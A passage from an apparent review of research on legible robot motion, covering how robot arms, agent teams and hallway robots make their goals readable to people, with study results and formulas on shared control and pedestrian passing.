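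The hybrid used a direct reach when other cups closely surrounded the target, and a wide one when the other cups were all on one side and the arm could approach from the free side. In preliminary tests, people had found wide movements more confusing than direct ones when cups were less than 50 centimeters apart. In the two-cup theory, the arm should exaggerate more when the cups are closer, but with more cups, an arm that swings wide of one may head straight towards another.

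The hybrid followed hand-written rules. Faria (2023), in *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, proposed building the observers into the mathematics instead. The method projects the path onto what each person would see, calculates a legibility score for each view, and takes the average:

Group legibility = (1/N) · (Legibility₁ + … + Legibility_N)

In simulations with three observers, Faria compared paths planned for the whole group with paths planned for one observer. The group path had the higher average, which the group planner was trying to maximize, in 25 of 36 comparisons. Some of the single-observer paths left another person's field of view. In the other 11 comparisons, the single-observer path had the higher average. Faria suggests that one person may have had an especially good view, which the group method diluted. A planner that adjusts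 a path step by step can also get stuck at a solution that is not the best, as Dragan and Srinivasa had warned.

Faria then showed videos of a simulated robot to 315 people online. Those who saw group paths took an average of 10.2 seconds to identify the target, compared with 11.3 seconds for those who saw single-observer paths. Participants also rated the group paths clearer, at 7.3 against 6.5. The times are imprecise because people answered only after clips of 6, 12 and 18 seconds. A good average also doesn't guarantee that everyone understands. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a higher average (0.7) than three scores of 0.65, but the person with the 0.3 might well move the wrong cup.

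### A robot that also reads the person's goal

In the tea study, only the person had anything to infer. In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues set up a task in which each partner had to infer what the other would do. The person picked up a cup on the left or right, and the robot took one from the opposite side. The robot then chose one of two bins to empty its cup into, and the person had to use the same bin.

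Eighteen students tried four versions of the robot. It moved either predictably or legibly towards the bin, and it either waited to see which cup was missing from the table or predicted the person's choice earlier by tracking a blue glove on their hand.

Legible motion raised people's ratings of the team's fluency and of the robot's contribution and capability. It had only a marginal effect on how soon people started moving towards the right bin (p < .09), and no effect on when they began to pour. Predicting the person's choice did not significantly improve performance. Chang and colleagues excluded the trials in which the glove tracking failed, so these results leave out most of the problems that faulty recognition would cause. Still, of the 14 people who thought one version was clearly best, seven chose the one with both legible motion and prediction, and four chose legible motion alone.

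The effect on speed may be weak partly because many participants were not trying to be fast. They timed their pouring to match the robot's, apparently as a way of working together. Someone who knows the right bin early but waits to pour with the robot doesn't finish any sooner. Time-based measures such as coordination time may therefore miss part of what people want from a partner, and can also lead researchers to mistake a courteous pause for confusion.

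### Teams of software agents

Agents can also make their goals clear through which jobs they take and in what order. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (Habibian and Losey, 2022) compared simulated robot teams that divided work as efficiently as possible with teams that divided it legibly, so that an observer could tell who was doing what. Among 50 participants, more people correctly predicted the roles in the legible teams, and more said they would join one. The participants only watched the robots, so the study does not show whether legibility would have made them quicker as team members.

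Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, measured teamwork directly, but with software in both roles. A leader knew the order in which the team had to collect six items on a grid, and a follower had to infer it from the leader's moves. Neither could pick up an item alone, so a follower that guessed wrong wasted steps. An ordinary leader learned to maximize the task's reward. A legible leader learned to maximize a different reward,

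r(x, a) = P(goal | x, a)

This reward is the probability that an agent taking action *a* in situation *x* is pursuing the leader's actual goal. In practice, a legible leader keeps well away from the other items as it reaches for its target. The reward is simpler to calculate than the score for a whole reach because it covers one move at a time and leaves out the earlier ones.

The researchers ran 250 simulations for each type of leader on each of seven grid sizes, using the same layouts for both types. Teams with a legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the seven sizes. On the other two, 5×5 and 8×8, the difference was about one step. On the three largest grids, followers identified the next item roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner with a legible leader. An open space gives the leader more routes to choose from, and some are much more informative than the direct one.

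The advantage was smaller in a second game, in which two hunters had to catch seven fleeing prey. On a 10×10 grid, the legible team needed about 90 steps and the ordinary team about 113. Both teams needed about 135 steps on a 15×15 grid and about 315 on a 20×20 grid. Followers of the legible leader still identified the next prey sooner on the 15×15 grid, but this did not make the team faster. Faria and colleagues suggest that on large grids a direct chase gives the prey less chance to cluster, which makes up for the leader's target being harder to identify. They propose that the leader switch to direct pursuit when clusters begin to form.

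These simulations isolate the leader's behavior better than an experiment with people could, because the simulated follower never gets tired, curious or polite. But the follower interprets moves with much the same kind of probability calculation that the leader's reward is based on, while a human partner might read the same detour as a mistake. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also trained software agents to make their goals recognizable to each other, but had every agent act legibly instead of only the leader.

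*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reports a method that produced more legible plans than the most efficient ones across several kinds of planning problem, though the loss of efficiency depended strongly on the problem. The method has not yet been tested with human observers in real settings.

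## Robot arms steered jointly by a person and a machine

The tea-order robot chose a cup, and the person had to work out which one. With an arm under shared control, the person chooses the object and the robot has to infer it from the joystick's movements. The robot then helps steer the arm towards the object it has inferred, but the person usually cannot see which object that is.

People with paralysis can use robot arms, often mounted on a wheelchair, to eat, drink and pick things up. Steering one without help from the machine is tedious, because a joystick moves along two axes and the arm has six or seven joints. Many users have to keep switching what the joystick controls, for example from sideways movement to height. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) traces machine assistance back to a 1963 manipulator for radioactive material, which could turn a crank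 even when the operator's movements were imprecise.

### From a push of the joystick to a movement of the arm

The robot reads the joystick many times a second. Each time, it updates its belief about the person's goal, picks the most likely goal and blends its own command with the person's. It usually updates the belief with Bayes' rule and the noisy-rational model, so evidence builds up over successive pushes. Suppose a tissue and a cup are on the table, and the robot starts with even odds. If each push is three times as likely from someone who wants the tissue as from someone who wants the cup, the robot's belief in the tissue rises to 75% after one push and 90% after two. If the objects lie in nearly the same direction, each push might be only 1.05 times as likely from someone who wants the tissue, and ten pushes would raise the belief to 62%.

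The robot then calculates the command that would take the arm towards the likeliest goal, and combines it with the person's:

u = (1 − α) · u_person + α · u_robot

Here α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that many earlier kinds of assistance fit this formula, and argued that α should depend on how confident the robot is. Help is "timid" if α stays small even when the robot is confident, and "aggressive" if α is large even when it is not. In their study with eight users, aggressive help was preferable on hard tasks, while opinions were split on easy ones. They listed the legibility of the robot's behavior among the remaining challenges.

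The person sees only the blended movement. If the person commands full speed to the left and the robot's command is full speed to the right, the arm stands still when α is 0.5 and moves right at 60% of full speed when α is 0.8. The person can tell that the arm is not obeying, but cannot tell whether it is heading for the wrong object, going round an obstacle or avoiding an awkward joint position.

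As in the tissue example from Liu and colleagues, a person who cannot see the robot's guess may keep steering after the robot has guessed correctly, or may notice a wrong guess late. Suppose the robot has chosen the cup, both objects are about 50 centimeters away, and the paths to them visibly diverge only after 30 centimeters. An arm moving at 5 centimeters a second will head for the cup for six seconds before the person can tell.

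### One controller with four displays

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this trouble comes from the guess being hidden. They kept the controller the same and changed only what people could see or hear of its guess. They recruited 25 people on a university campus. In one task, people used the arm to put drinks and mustard bottles on the right shelves. In the other, they picked a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a can out of a cluttered group of six objects and put each in the correct recycling bin.

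Everyone did both tasks with no help, with help but no display, and with help plus each of four displays:

- The sparse visual display drew a box on a tablet image around the object that the robot had inferred.
- The rich visual display drew a box around every candidate, with its name and a confidence score.
- The sparse audio display spoke the object's name whenever the guess changed.
- The rich audio display read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%, along with the percentage.

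The controller came from the same group's earlier work. There, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, gave each object a score:

c(g) = 0.3 · (agreement with the joystick) + 0.7 · e^(−distance to g)

Agreement is 1 if the person pushes the joystick fully towards the object and −1 if they push it directly away. Suppose the person points the joystick straight at a bottle 50 centimeters from the robot's hand, and a cup stands 20 centimeters from the hand, 45° to one side. With distances in meters, the bottle scores 0.72 and the cup scores 0.79, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup.

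Steering 45° to the other side of the bottle would correct the robot's wrong guess, because the bottle would then score 0.64 and the cup 0.57. But only someone who knows the guess is wrong has a reason to steer that way. A display of the robot's guesses can therefore make them more accurate by changing how people steer, without any change to the controller.

In both tasks, each of the four displays significantly increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the person's actual goal, and significantly reduced how often the guess changed. The displays did not differ significantly from one another on either measure.

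Belsare and colleagues treat each change in the robot's guess as a sign that the person was correcting the robot, which is reasonable with a fixed controller. But neither measure shows whether people finished sooner or steered less. People also knew which version they were using, which may have affected their ratings.

Trust increased less consistently. In the sorting task, people rated their trust at 5.52 out of 7 with the sparse visual display and 4.56 with no display, the only significant increase in either task. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect on trust depends on the task. The evidence for that is weak, because trust rose nearly as much with the same display in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, though that increase was not significant. At the end, people said the visual displays had helped them understand and trust the robot more than the spoken ones.

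### How much of the belief to show

Showing the robot's full belief brought no reliable benefit over showing only its top guess. A study of 25 people could miss a small benefit, but the result at least suggests that most of the gain comes from naming the object. People's favorites varied more:

| Favorite version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 4% | 8% |
| Help, no display | 8% | 4% |
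| Sparse audio | 12% | 16% |
| Rich audio | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |

In the simpler shelving task, about half of the participants chose the display with all the scores. One participant liked seeing the scores in that task but did not look at them at all in the sorting task, where six labeled boxes crowded the picture.

In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) tested whether a display reduces the effort of steering. Ten people steered a robot arm to a green cube, with and without a screen showing the robot's belief as percentages. They steered less when they could see the percentages, but the statistical test treated 30 pairs of trials as if they came from 30 people, so the result is less certain than it looks. In an online version, 25 people watched an animated arm and chose whether to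 intervene. They were also more willing to let the robot continue when they could see its belief.

Hoegerman and colleagues also report that people were more likely to step in when the robot was wrong. If so, someone who can see on a display that the robot has correctly inferred the fork has little reason to keep pushing the joystick towards it, so a further push is weaker evidence for the fork than it would be without a display. The researchers changed the robot's model of the user to allow for this, and also gave the robot more control the longer the person left the joystick alone. In a further study, 12 people needed to steer less with the new method in each of three kitchen tasks.

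Showing people which object the robot has inferred they want is not always enough to make them give it control. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, gave 27 people a headset that could overlay graphics on the real scene. One group saw a sphere around the inferred object, another saw the sphere and the robot's planned path, and a third saw neither. The table shows how much of each successful reach people left to the robot.

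| What people saw | Share of the reach without steering |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| Inferred object | 39% |
| Inferred object and planned path | 58% |

Only the display with the path made a significant difference. With about nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the sphere alone. Still, the result makes sense, because the robot did not always head straight for an object but moved through two or three preset points to grasp it. Someone who knew the robot had inferred that they wanted the houseplant might still grab the joystick when the arm swung away from it.

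This need not contradict Belsare and colleagues, who measured whether the robot's guess was right, not whether people let go. To decide whether to correct the robot, a person needs to know which object it has inferred, but before letting go they may also need to know how it will reach that object.

### Showing the guess through movement

Liu and colleagues tried to do without a display. In their system, an arm that has inferred the tissue leans away from the cup as it moves. The planner for the tea-order robot chose a whole legible path in advance, but that does not work well when a person may push the joystick at any moment. Liu and colleagues therefore score one small movement at a time:

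L(a) = log P(a | g\*) − log P(a | g′)

Here *a* is a possible movement, g\* is the goal that the robot has inferred, and g′ is the other goal that best fits the movement. P is the noisy-rational model of the person. The score is high if someone steering towards g\* would be much more likely to make that movement than someone steering towards any other goal. It is zero if the movement fits g\* and g′ equally well.

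The robot chooses the movement with the highest value of

λ · L(a) + Q(a)

where Q(a) is the remaining distance to the inferred goal with a minus sign in front, so getting closer raises it. The number λ sets how much legibility matters. At λ = 0, the robot goes straight to the inferred goal, as in standard shared control.

They first tested the method with 20 people steering a dot across a screen 800 pixels wide. The dot started at (100, 300), and the two targets were at (650, 290) and (680, 310). From the starting point, the directions to the targets differ by only about 2°. Halfway across, the straight paths to them are still about 10 pixels apart.

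A short step straight towards the first target brings the dot 1 unit closer to it and 0.9994 units closer to the second, so the step reveals almost nothing about which target is intended. A step of the same length angled 30° off that line, away from the second target, brings the dot 0.866 units closer to the first and 0.848 units closer to the second. The difference between the two targets is then about 30 times as large, but the dot makes 13% less progress towards the first. If the noisy-rational model's β is 1, the best first step is about 10° off the direct line for λ = 5 and 19° for λ = 10, the two values used in the study.

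In 15 trials per person, the dot stopped halfway. People then said whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. They rated the robot out of 10 in separate trials.

| | Standard | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the target it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rating for intuitiveness | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
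| Rating for collaboration | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With two targets, random guessing would give 50%, so standard motion revealed almost nothing about the robot's guess. People also pushed the joystick less hard with both legible settings. The stronger setting did not significantly improve understanding or reduce effort any further, and some people found it too assertive.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the layout. With targets 2° apart, a straight reach shows almost nothing about which one the robot has inferred, so a small detour helps a great deal. If the tissue were on the left of the table and the cup on the right, a straight reach would soon show which one the robot had inferred, as it did for the tea-order robot when the cups were far apart.

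The narrow layout also makes it harder for the robot to guess which target a person wants, because pushing straight towards either one gives it almost no evidence. Some of the people who said "no" in the standard trials may therefore have been right. A legible movement exposes a wrong guess early enough for the person to correct it, so part of the improvement may come from the robot guessing better, not only from people seeing its guess sooner.

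### The cost on a real arm

Liu and colleagues then had 15 people use a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimeters apart, with λ = 1. On average, people pushed the joystick 27% less hard with legible motion than with standard motion. Ratings rose from 5.1 to 8.3 for intuitiveness and from 5.3 to 8.2 for collaboration. The average reach took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, and the test statistic implies that all 15 people were slower.

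The 27% fall in how hard people pushed, on average, at each moment slightly overstates the saving, because the legible reaches took longer. Multiplying the average push by the average duration gives a fall of about 18% in the total effort for a reach. That could still be worth an extra 1.2 seconds to someone who finds the joystick tiring, but someone who steers without trouble and wants a drink quickly might prefer the direct reach.

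### Screens, speech, touch and movement

None of these studies compared a screen with legible motion on the same arm, so the choice between them rests on separate experiments. A screen doesn't slow the arm and can name several candidates at once, but people have to look away from the arm to read it. Legible motion appears where people are already looking and needs no extra equipment, but it takes longer and can show only the robot's top guess. It may also fail when one object is directly behind another, because the arm may have no useful way to lean toward just one of them. Liu and colleagues did not test that layout or scenes with many objects.

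A few of Belsare and colleagues' participants preferred short spoken cues because speech leaves the eyes free. Full spoken explanations worked badly for many people, and one said they made it impossible to concentrate. A sentence giving the robot's confidence in each of two guesses, a bottle and a cup, takes about eight seconds to say. An arm moving at 5 centimeters a second travels 40 centimeters in that time, and the robot's guess may have changed before the sentence ends.

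Both screens and legible motion depend on the person watching. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, had ten people guide a robot arm while playing a game on a screen, and they could not watch both at once. They did not spend significantly less time steering with a headset that drew the arm's likely paths than with a display on the game screen. A wristband that squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed a decision improved their game scores. People spent the least time steering when they had both the headset and the wristband, because they could ignore the robot until it needed them and then see what it had inferred.

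The arm's own resistance can also carry the message. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, made an arm respond more sluggishly when the person steered away from the inferred goal. While the robot is unsure, the resistance is

d = d₁ − d₂ · cos(angle from the robot's direction)

With d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, the resistance is 1 towards the inferred goal and 3 in the opposite direction. As the robot's confidence in that goal rises, d₂ increases and so does the difference in resistance. Above a set confidence level, the arm pulls towards the goal.

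Twelve people used the arm with this new version, with standard shared control, and with no help. They kept to one object in some trials, switched once in others, and sometimes wavered between two. Compared with no help, standard shared control saved time but did not make the person's and the robot's commands agree more, and when people wavered, the commands agreed less. The new version improved both speed and agreement, and ten of the 12 people preferred it.

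Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that people coordinate better when they understand the robot's intent. But the added force also pushes the arm and steers away from awkward arm positions, so a person might go faster even without understanding the intent. Belsare and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of information better because it uses a box on a tablet, which doesn't move the arm.

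### When the robot is confident and wrong

Neither of the June 2026 studies deliberately tested what happens when the robot is sure of the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make such a mistake more obvious and also harder to overcome. Their rule for dividing control shows why. While the person is steering, the person's share is

w = 0.6 − 0.4 · A · D

A rises from 0 to 1 as the robot's confidence goes from 60% to 100%, and D rises from 0 to 1 as the arm gets closer to the inferred goal. In the simulation, a robot that was 90% confident left the person 49% of the control at the start and 30% within 100 pixels of the target. At full confidence, the person's share fell to 20%.

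A robot that has inferred the wrong goal would therefore have the most control just before it reaches the wrong object. If the person lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely, even when its confidence in the inferred goal is low. Legible motion should at least reveal the mistake earlier, while the person still has a larger share of control. It is unclear whether this benefit outweighs the stronger push towards the wrong object.

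Belsare and colleagues' 2025 study tested a robot that was confidently wrong about the person's goal, although without a display. Eighteen people had to grasp an object behind and between two others. One version of the controller listed only the two front objects as possible goals, so it always assigned high confidence to a wrong one. A person's pushes towards the real target could not help, because that target was not on the list. One participant watched the arm alternate between the wrong objects and said it was "stuck in an infinite loop". People could finish only because the controller never took more than 80% of the control.

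Participants did significantly worse with this controller than with no help, rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7 instead of 1.6, and none of them preferred it. A version that found all three objects with a camera did not have this problem. It also hid its guess, so in this task the wrong guess caused the problem and correcting it was enough. In 2025, Belsare and colleagues changed the accuracy of the guess without showing it to people. In 2026, they kept the controller the same and changed whether people could see the guess. Both changes mattered, but the tasks and measures differed too much to say which mattered more.

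A display might have shown people that the object they wanted had no box around it, so that they could turn the help off instead of steering against it. It would not have added that object to the robot's list.

The robot can also give way when a person pushes back, without showing its guess at all. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blended joystick commands with those of a general-purpose model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One of their rules sets the robot's share to

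α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the two commands. If they point the same way, the robot has 99.8% of the control. If they are at right angles, each side has half, and if they are opposite, the robot has only 0.2%.

On two difficult tasks with a real arm, the model alone succeeded 8% of the time and people alone 35%. Together they succeeded 67% of the time with this rule, and 77% with a simpler one that gave the person full control whenever they pushed. A helper that usually fails by itself can therefore be useful without revealing its plan, as long as the person can easily overrule it.

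Giving way works less well when the two commands only partly conflict. Zhou and colleagues describe an arm approaching an obstacle, where the model's command is to pass on the left and the person steers right. Blending the two commands may send the arm straight into the obstacle. The person and the robot have the same goal and either route would do, so here it would help the person to know which way the robot is about to go.

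### People who would rather steer

Some people may not want the help even when they understand it. In Belsare and colleagues' 2025 study, three of the 18 participants preferred steering alone in every task, including one where the robot knew every possible goal. They rated their trust in unassisted steering at an average of 6.0 out of 7, compared with about 4 for either kind of help. Brooks and Szafir found that showing the path led people to let the robot do more of the reaching, but did not significantly improve their ratings of the system's usability.

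Developers intend many of these arms for people with motor impairments, who have rarely taken part in the tests. Belsare and colleagues leave such users to future work, and Liu and colleagues report no test with them. Zhou and colleagues included one man with quadriplegia, an experienced user of robot arms, who steered with large joysticks he could move with his shoulders. With the machine's help, he finished the real-arm tasks about 16% faster and succeeded just as often, but he found steering with help more demanding than steering alone and ranked it lower. By contrast, none of the 13 able-bodied people who used the real arm ranked steering alone first.

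One man's preference cannot show what most users with quadriplegia would want. Zhou and colleagues suggest that his unusual skill may explain his preference. He also had no training with the assisted versions and did not know which one he was using. He might have liked the help more if he had known what the arm was about to do, or he might have preferred to steer the arm himself.

Longer use could also change how much it helps to show the robot's guess. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that few systems have been used repeatedly in people's homes, and that much of the research took place in laboratories where mistakes had minor consequences. After a month with the same arm, a person may learn to predict its movements and need fewer cues. But someone reaching for a full cup of hot tea at home would still want to know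 about a wrong guess before the arm knocked the cup over.

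## A robot and a pedestrian in a hallway: which intention has to be shown

In the experiments with robot arms, people needed to know which object the arm was heading for. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor already knows it must be heading for the other end, but needs to know whether it will pass on the left or the right. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis compared a robot that made its destination clear with one that made its passing side clear. Their robot shares space with a person without assisting anyone, but the person's next step still depends on the robot's, and an assistant that moves around a building would have the same problem.

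People usually pass each other in a hallway without thinking about it. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009), 40 volunteers walked along a narrow corridor. They slowed down mainly when another person was directly ahead and they had to choose a side. If the other person was off to one side, they kept their speed and adjusted their direction. Sometimes both people step the same way. *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking* (Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland, 2026) calls this mutual hesitation. Neither person cares much which side they take, as long as the other doesn't block it.

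### One controller, five strategies

Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long out of room dividers. Forty-five people, mostly in their early twenties, walked back and forth putting colored stickers on an easel at each end. Each time, a wheeled robot drove toward them head-on at 0.33 meters a second, less than a third of people's walking speed. Everyone made six crossings with each of five strategies, in varying order.

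All five strategies used the same kind of controller. Twenty times a second, it compared 250 possible movements over the next three seconds, assuming that the person would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. It then chose its next movement to keep this cost low:

cost = a · (functional cost) − b · w · P(g\* | movement)

The functional cost covers safety, progress and obstacles. P(g\* | movement) is the probability that a watching pedestrian would give to the robot's true intention, g\*. The numbers a and b set how much each part matters. The weight w is ten times as large for the first step of the movement as for the last, which favors early clues. The strategies differ in what counts as an intention:

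- **No legibility** leaves out the second term, so the robot only makes progress and avoids collisions.
- **Destination** treats the two ends of the hallway as the possible intentions.
- **Fixed passing side** uses points to the left and right of the hallway's end. The researchers assigned a side at random, and the robot kept to it throughout the encounter.
- **Adaptive passing side** uses the same points, but the robot infers which side the person is likely to take and aims for the other.
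- **Social momentum**, which Mavrogiannis and others had developed earlier, works with the motion of the robot and the person together and replaces the probability with a different reward.

Seen from above, two walkers who each keep to their own right turn anticlockwise around the point midway between them. If they keep left, they turn clockwise. Angular momentum measures this turning, and its sign shows the passing side while its size shows how clear the choice is. In a hallway, it is proportional to the walkers' sideways offset times the speed at which they approach each other. At an approach speed of 1.4 meters a second and an offset of 10 centimeters, the product is 0.14. If the robot moves another 30 centimeters in the direction that widens the offset, the product rises to 0.56. The strategy rewards a larger value with the same sign, so a small sideways move by either walker can grow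 into a clear choice.

### A pedestrian who is not paying attention

For the destination and passing-side strategies, the controller calculates the pedestrian's belief using the noisy-rational model with 1/λ in place of β. Goyal and colleagues use λ to represent inattention. Suppose that a movement costs 1 less if the robot means to pass on the left than if it means to pass on the right. At λ = 0.5, the movement makes the pedestrian 88% sure of the left. At λ = 4, the pedestrian is only 56% sure, and as λ increases further, the belief approaches 50%. To make the pedestrian 88% sure at λ = 4, the robot would need a movement with a cost difference of 8.

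The formula is a crude model of distraction. In the formula, an inattentive person sees the whole movement but draws a weak conclusion from it. Someone reading a text message might instead see nothing for two seconds, then look up and understand at once. Goyal and colleagues later tested distracted people, but left having the robot adjust λ to future work.

### Which strategies worked

The researchers measured how early each pair settled on a side. At every moment, they calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They treated the conflict as resolved once this distance stayed at 0.8 meters or more, and counted the seconds from then until the two were closest.

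They also measured the robot's share of the avoidance, using a method from *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025). The method compares what happened with what would have happened if the robot had kept its speed and direction. Suppose a conflict score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, but would have fallen only to 0.6 without the robot's change. The robot then accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 reduction, or a third.

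| Strategy | Conflict resolved before closest point | Robot's share | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

All three passing-side strategies resolved the conflict significantly earlier than the other two strategies, and social momentum resolved it significantly earlier than all the others. At typical speeds, the robot and the person were about 2.3 meters apart when they settled on a side with social momentum, and about 40 centimeters apart with no legibility. The robot's share differed significantly between every pair of strategies except adaptive and fixed.

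People also moved more smoothly with each passing-side strategy. Their average acceleration, which rises with abrupt changes in speed, was significantly lower than when the robot signaled its destination or signaled nothing. A measure of unnecessary turning did not differ significantly between conditions.

People rated the two strategies that adapted to the person as significantly more competent than the other three. They also found the adaptive side strategy significantly more comfortable than the fixed side and destination strategies. They found the destination strategy more frustrating and more mentally and physically demanding than either adaptive strategy. Ratings of effort did not differ significantly.

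Showing the robot's destination was no better than showing nothing, and the robot did a significantly smaller share of the avoiding. The reward for heading clearly towards the end of the hallway probably discouraged it from stepping aside. One participant complained that it "ignored my location".

People also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot wanted to go. Their ratings did not differ significantly between strategies, perhaps because they took the question to be about the robot's destination, which was always obvious. Nobody asked them which side they expected the robot to take, so the evidence that they could tell comes from how they moved.

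That evidence is indirect. A robot that moves aside makes more room even if the person has understood nothing. The timing measure also favors social momentum, because dividing the angular momentum by the approach speed gives a number proportional to the predicted distance between robot and person. Still, the robot did less than a quarter of the avoiding under every strategy, so people must have moved over earlier too. The robot's share was probably small partly because it was slow. When Probst and colleagues simulated one agent overtaking another, the faster agent did more of the avoiding, although both used the same avoidance rules. They also warn that a small share is not always a fault, since nobody expects a walker to dodge a robot coming up from behind.

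### A hidden side, or no side at all

A robot with no legibility may not be hiding its passing side. It may not have chosen one yet. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, designed a robot that makes up its mind as a person approaches. Its preference z is positive for left and negative for right. When a person walks straight at it and it has no bias, the preference changes according to

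dz/dt = −d · z + u · tanh(α · z)

Here u is the robot's attention to the person, and d and α are fixed numbers. Near z = 0, the right-hand side is about (α · u − d) · z. A slight preference therefore fades while u is below d/α and grows once u is above it. The robot's attention rises as the person gets closer, so the robot soon commits to one side, even if the person does nothing to avoid the robot.

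In the hallway experiment, the fixed-side robot had a side from the start and showed it, while the robot with no legibility had no reason to pick one until it needed to avoid a collision. The difference between their results therefore combines the effect of deciding early with the effect of revealing the decision. To isolate the effect of revealing it, researchers would need a robot that chooses its side early but gives no sign of it until late.

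An older experiment, *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019), comes closer because it changed only the robot's signal, not its movement. The robot always moved to its left in a hallway, although North Americans usually keep right. It signaled 4 meters from the person and moved over at 2.75 meters, which usually left too little time to react to the movement itself. When the robot used flashing turn signals, all 11 participants came into conflict with it, meaning they passed within a meter of it. When a head on a screen turned towards the side the robot would take, 8 of 16 did. The groups were small, but the difference was significant.

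The lights and the turning head both gave the right information, but only the turning head helped people who had never seen the robot before. Hart and colleagues had found earlier that people could understand the lights after watching the robot use them once.

### Walking while listening to something else

For their second experiment, Goyal and colleagues recruited another 45 people, who listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. The researchers tested three strategies: no legibility, adaptive side and social momentum. They reused the results of the first experiment as the comparison without distraction.

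The task did distract people. They rated mental demand at 8.6 out of 21, compared with 4.1 in the first experiment, and walked at 0.96 meters a second instead of 1.11. They still moved more smoothly with the legible strategies, though only the difference between social momentum and no legibility was significant. Conflicts were resolved 2.35 seconds before the closest point with social momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 with no legibility, and all the differences were significant. The robot's shares, in the same order, were 24%, 23% and 20%, with both legible strategies significantly above no legibility.

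Ratings did not differ significantly between the three strategies. This may be partly chance in the second group, because Goyal and colleagues found no evidence that distraction changed the strategies' effect on any measure, including the ratings. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that distracted people benefit from legible motion without noticing, which is roughly what they suggest.

The results did not support the hypothesis that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones. Social momentum's advantage in smoothness looked larger among fast walkers, but the test for a combined effect of strategy, speed and distraction was not significant.

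The distraction was also mild. Listening leaves the eyes mostly free, and the robot was slow enough that people could safely look away. Sato and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which two people walking towards each other coordinated worse when phone use disrupted their ability to anticipate each other, but not when sunglasses hid their eyes. This suggests that walkers rely more on each other's body movements than on eye contact. People may notice out of the corner of an eye that a robot is swinging wide, but they might miss it while typing.

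### Keeping to the right

People may not need the robot to signal if it follows the local custom for which side to pass on. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* reports that 81% of people passed on the right in one French experiment, and more than 95% did so in a virtual corridor in Switzerland. Moussaïd and colleagues found only a slight preference for the right when people walked around someone standing still, and a stronger one when both people were moving. In Japan, people tend to keep left.

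Custom also affected encounters in Goyal and colleagues' hallway, 69% of which ended on the same side. But custom cannot explain why the passing-side strategies did better. The destination and no-legibility strategies left the choice of side to the person and ended on the usual side most often, in 81% and 76% of encounters. The fixed-side robot, whose side was random, followed the custom only about half the time, yet people settled on a side sooner and walked more smoothly with that robot.

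Custom and courtesy are harder to rule out as explanations for the ratings. The fixed-side robot scored the same for competence as the robot with no legibility. Scores rose only when the robot also adapted to the person, and people may simply like a robot that gets out of their way. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptive strategies do not separate the effects of clear signals from those of accommodating behavior.

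They also didn't test a robot that always keeps to the usual side. Ikeda, Higger and colleagues, in *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, showed 166 people four videos of a four-legged robot passing someone in a hallway. In one video, the robot kept right, moved slowly and pointed its arm where it was going. Each of the others left out one of these behaviors. Viewers ranked the robot that didn't keep right last, below the one that didn't point. But it walked down the middle of a hallway only 1.5 meters wide, so viewers may have disliked it for taking up space. They had also just watched a video of people keeping right, and none of the viewers had to get past the robot themselves.

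A robot that reliably keeps right could show which side it will pass on without a special signal, provided people know it follows this custom. It would still need a signal whenever it had to break the custom, for example to get around a parked cart.

### From passing a robot to being helped by one

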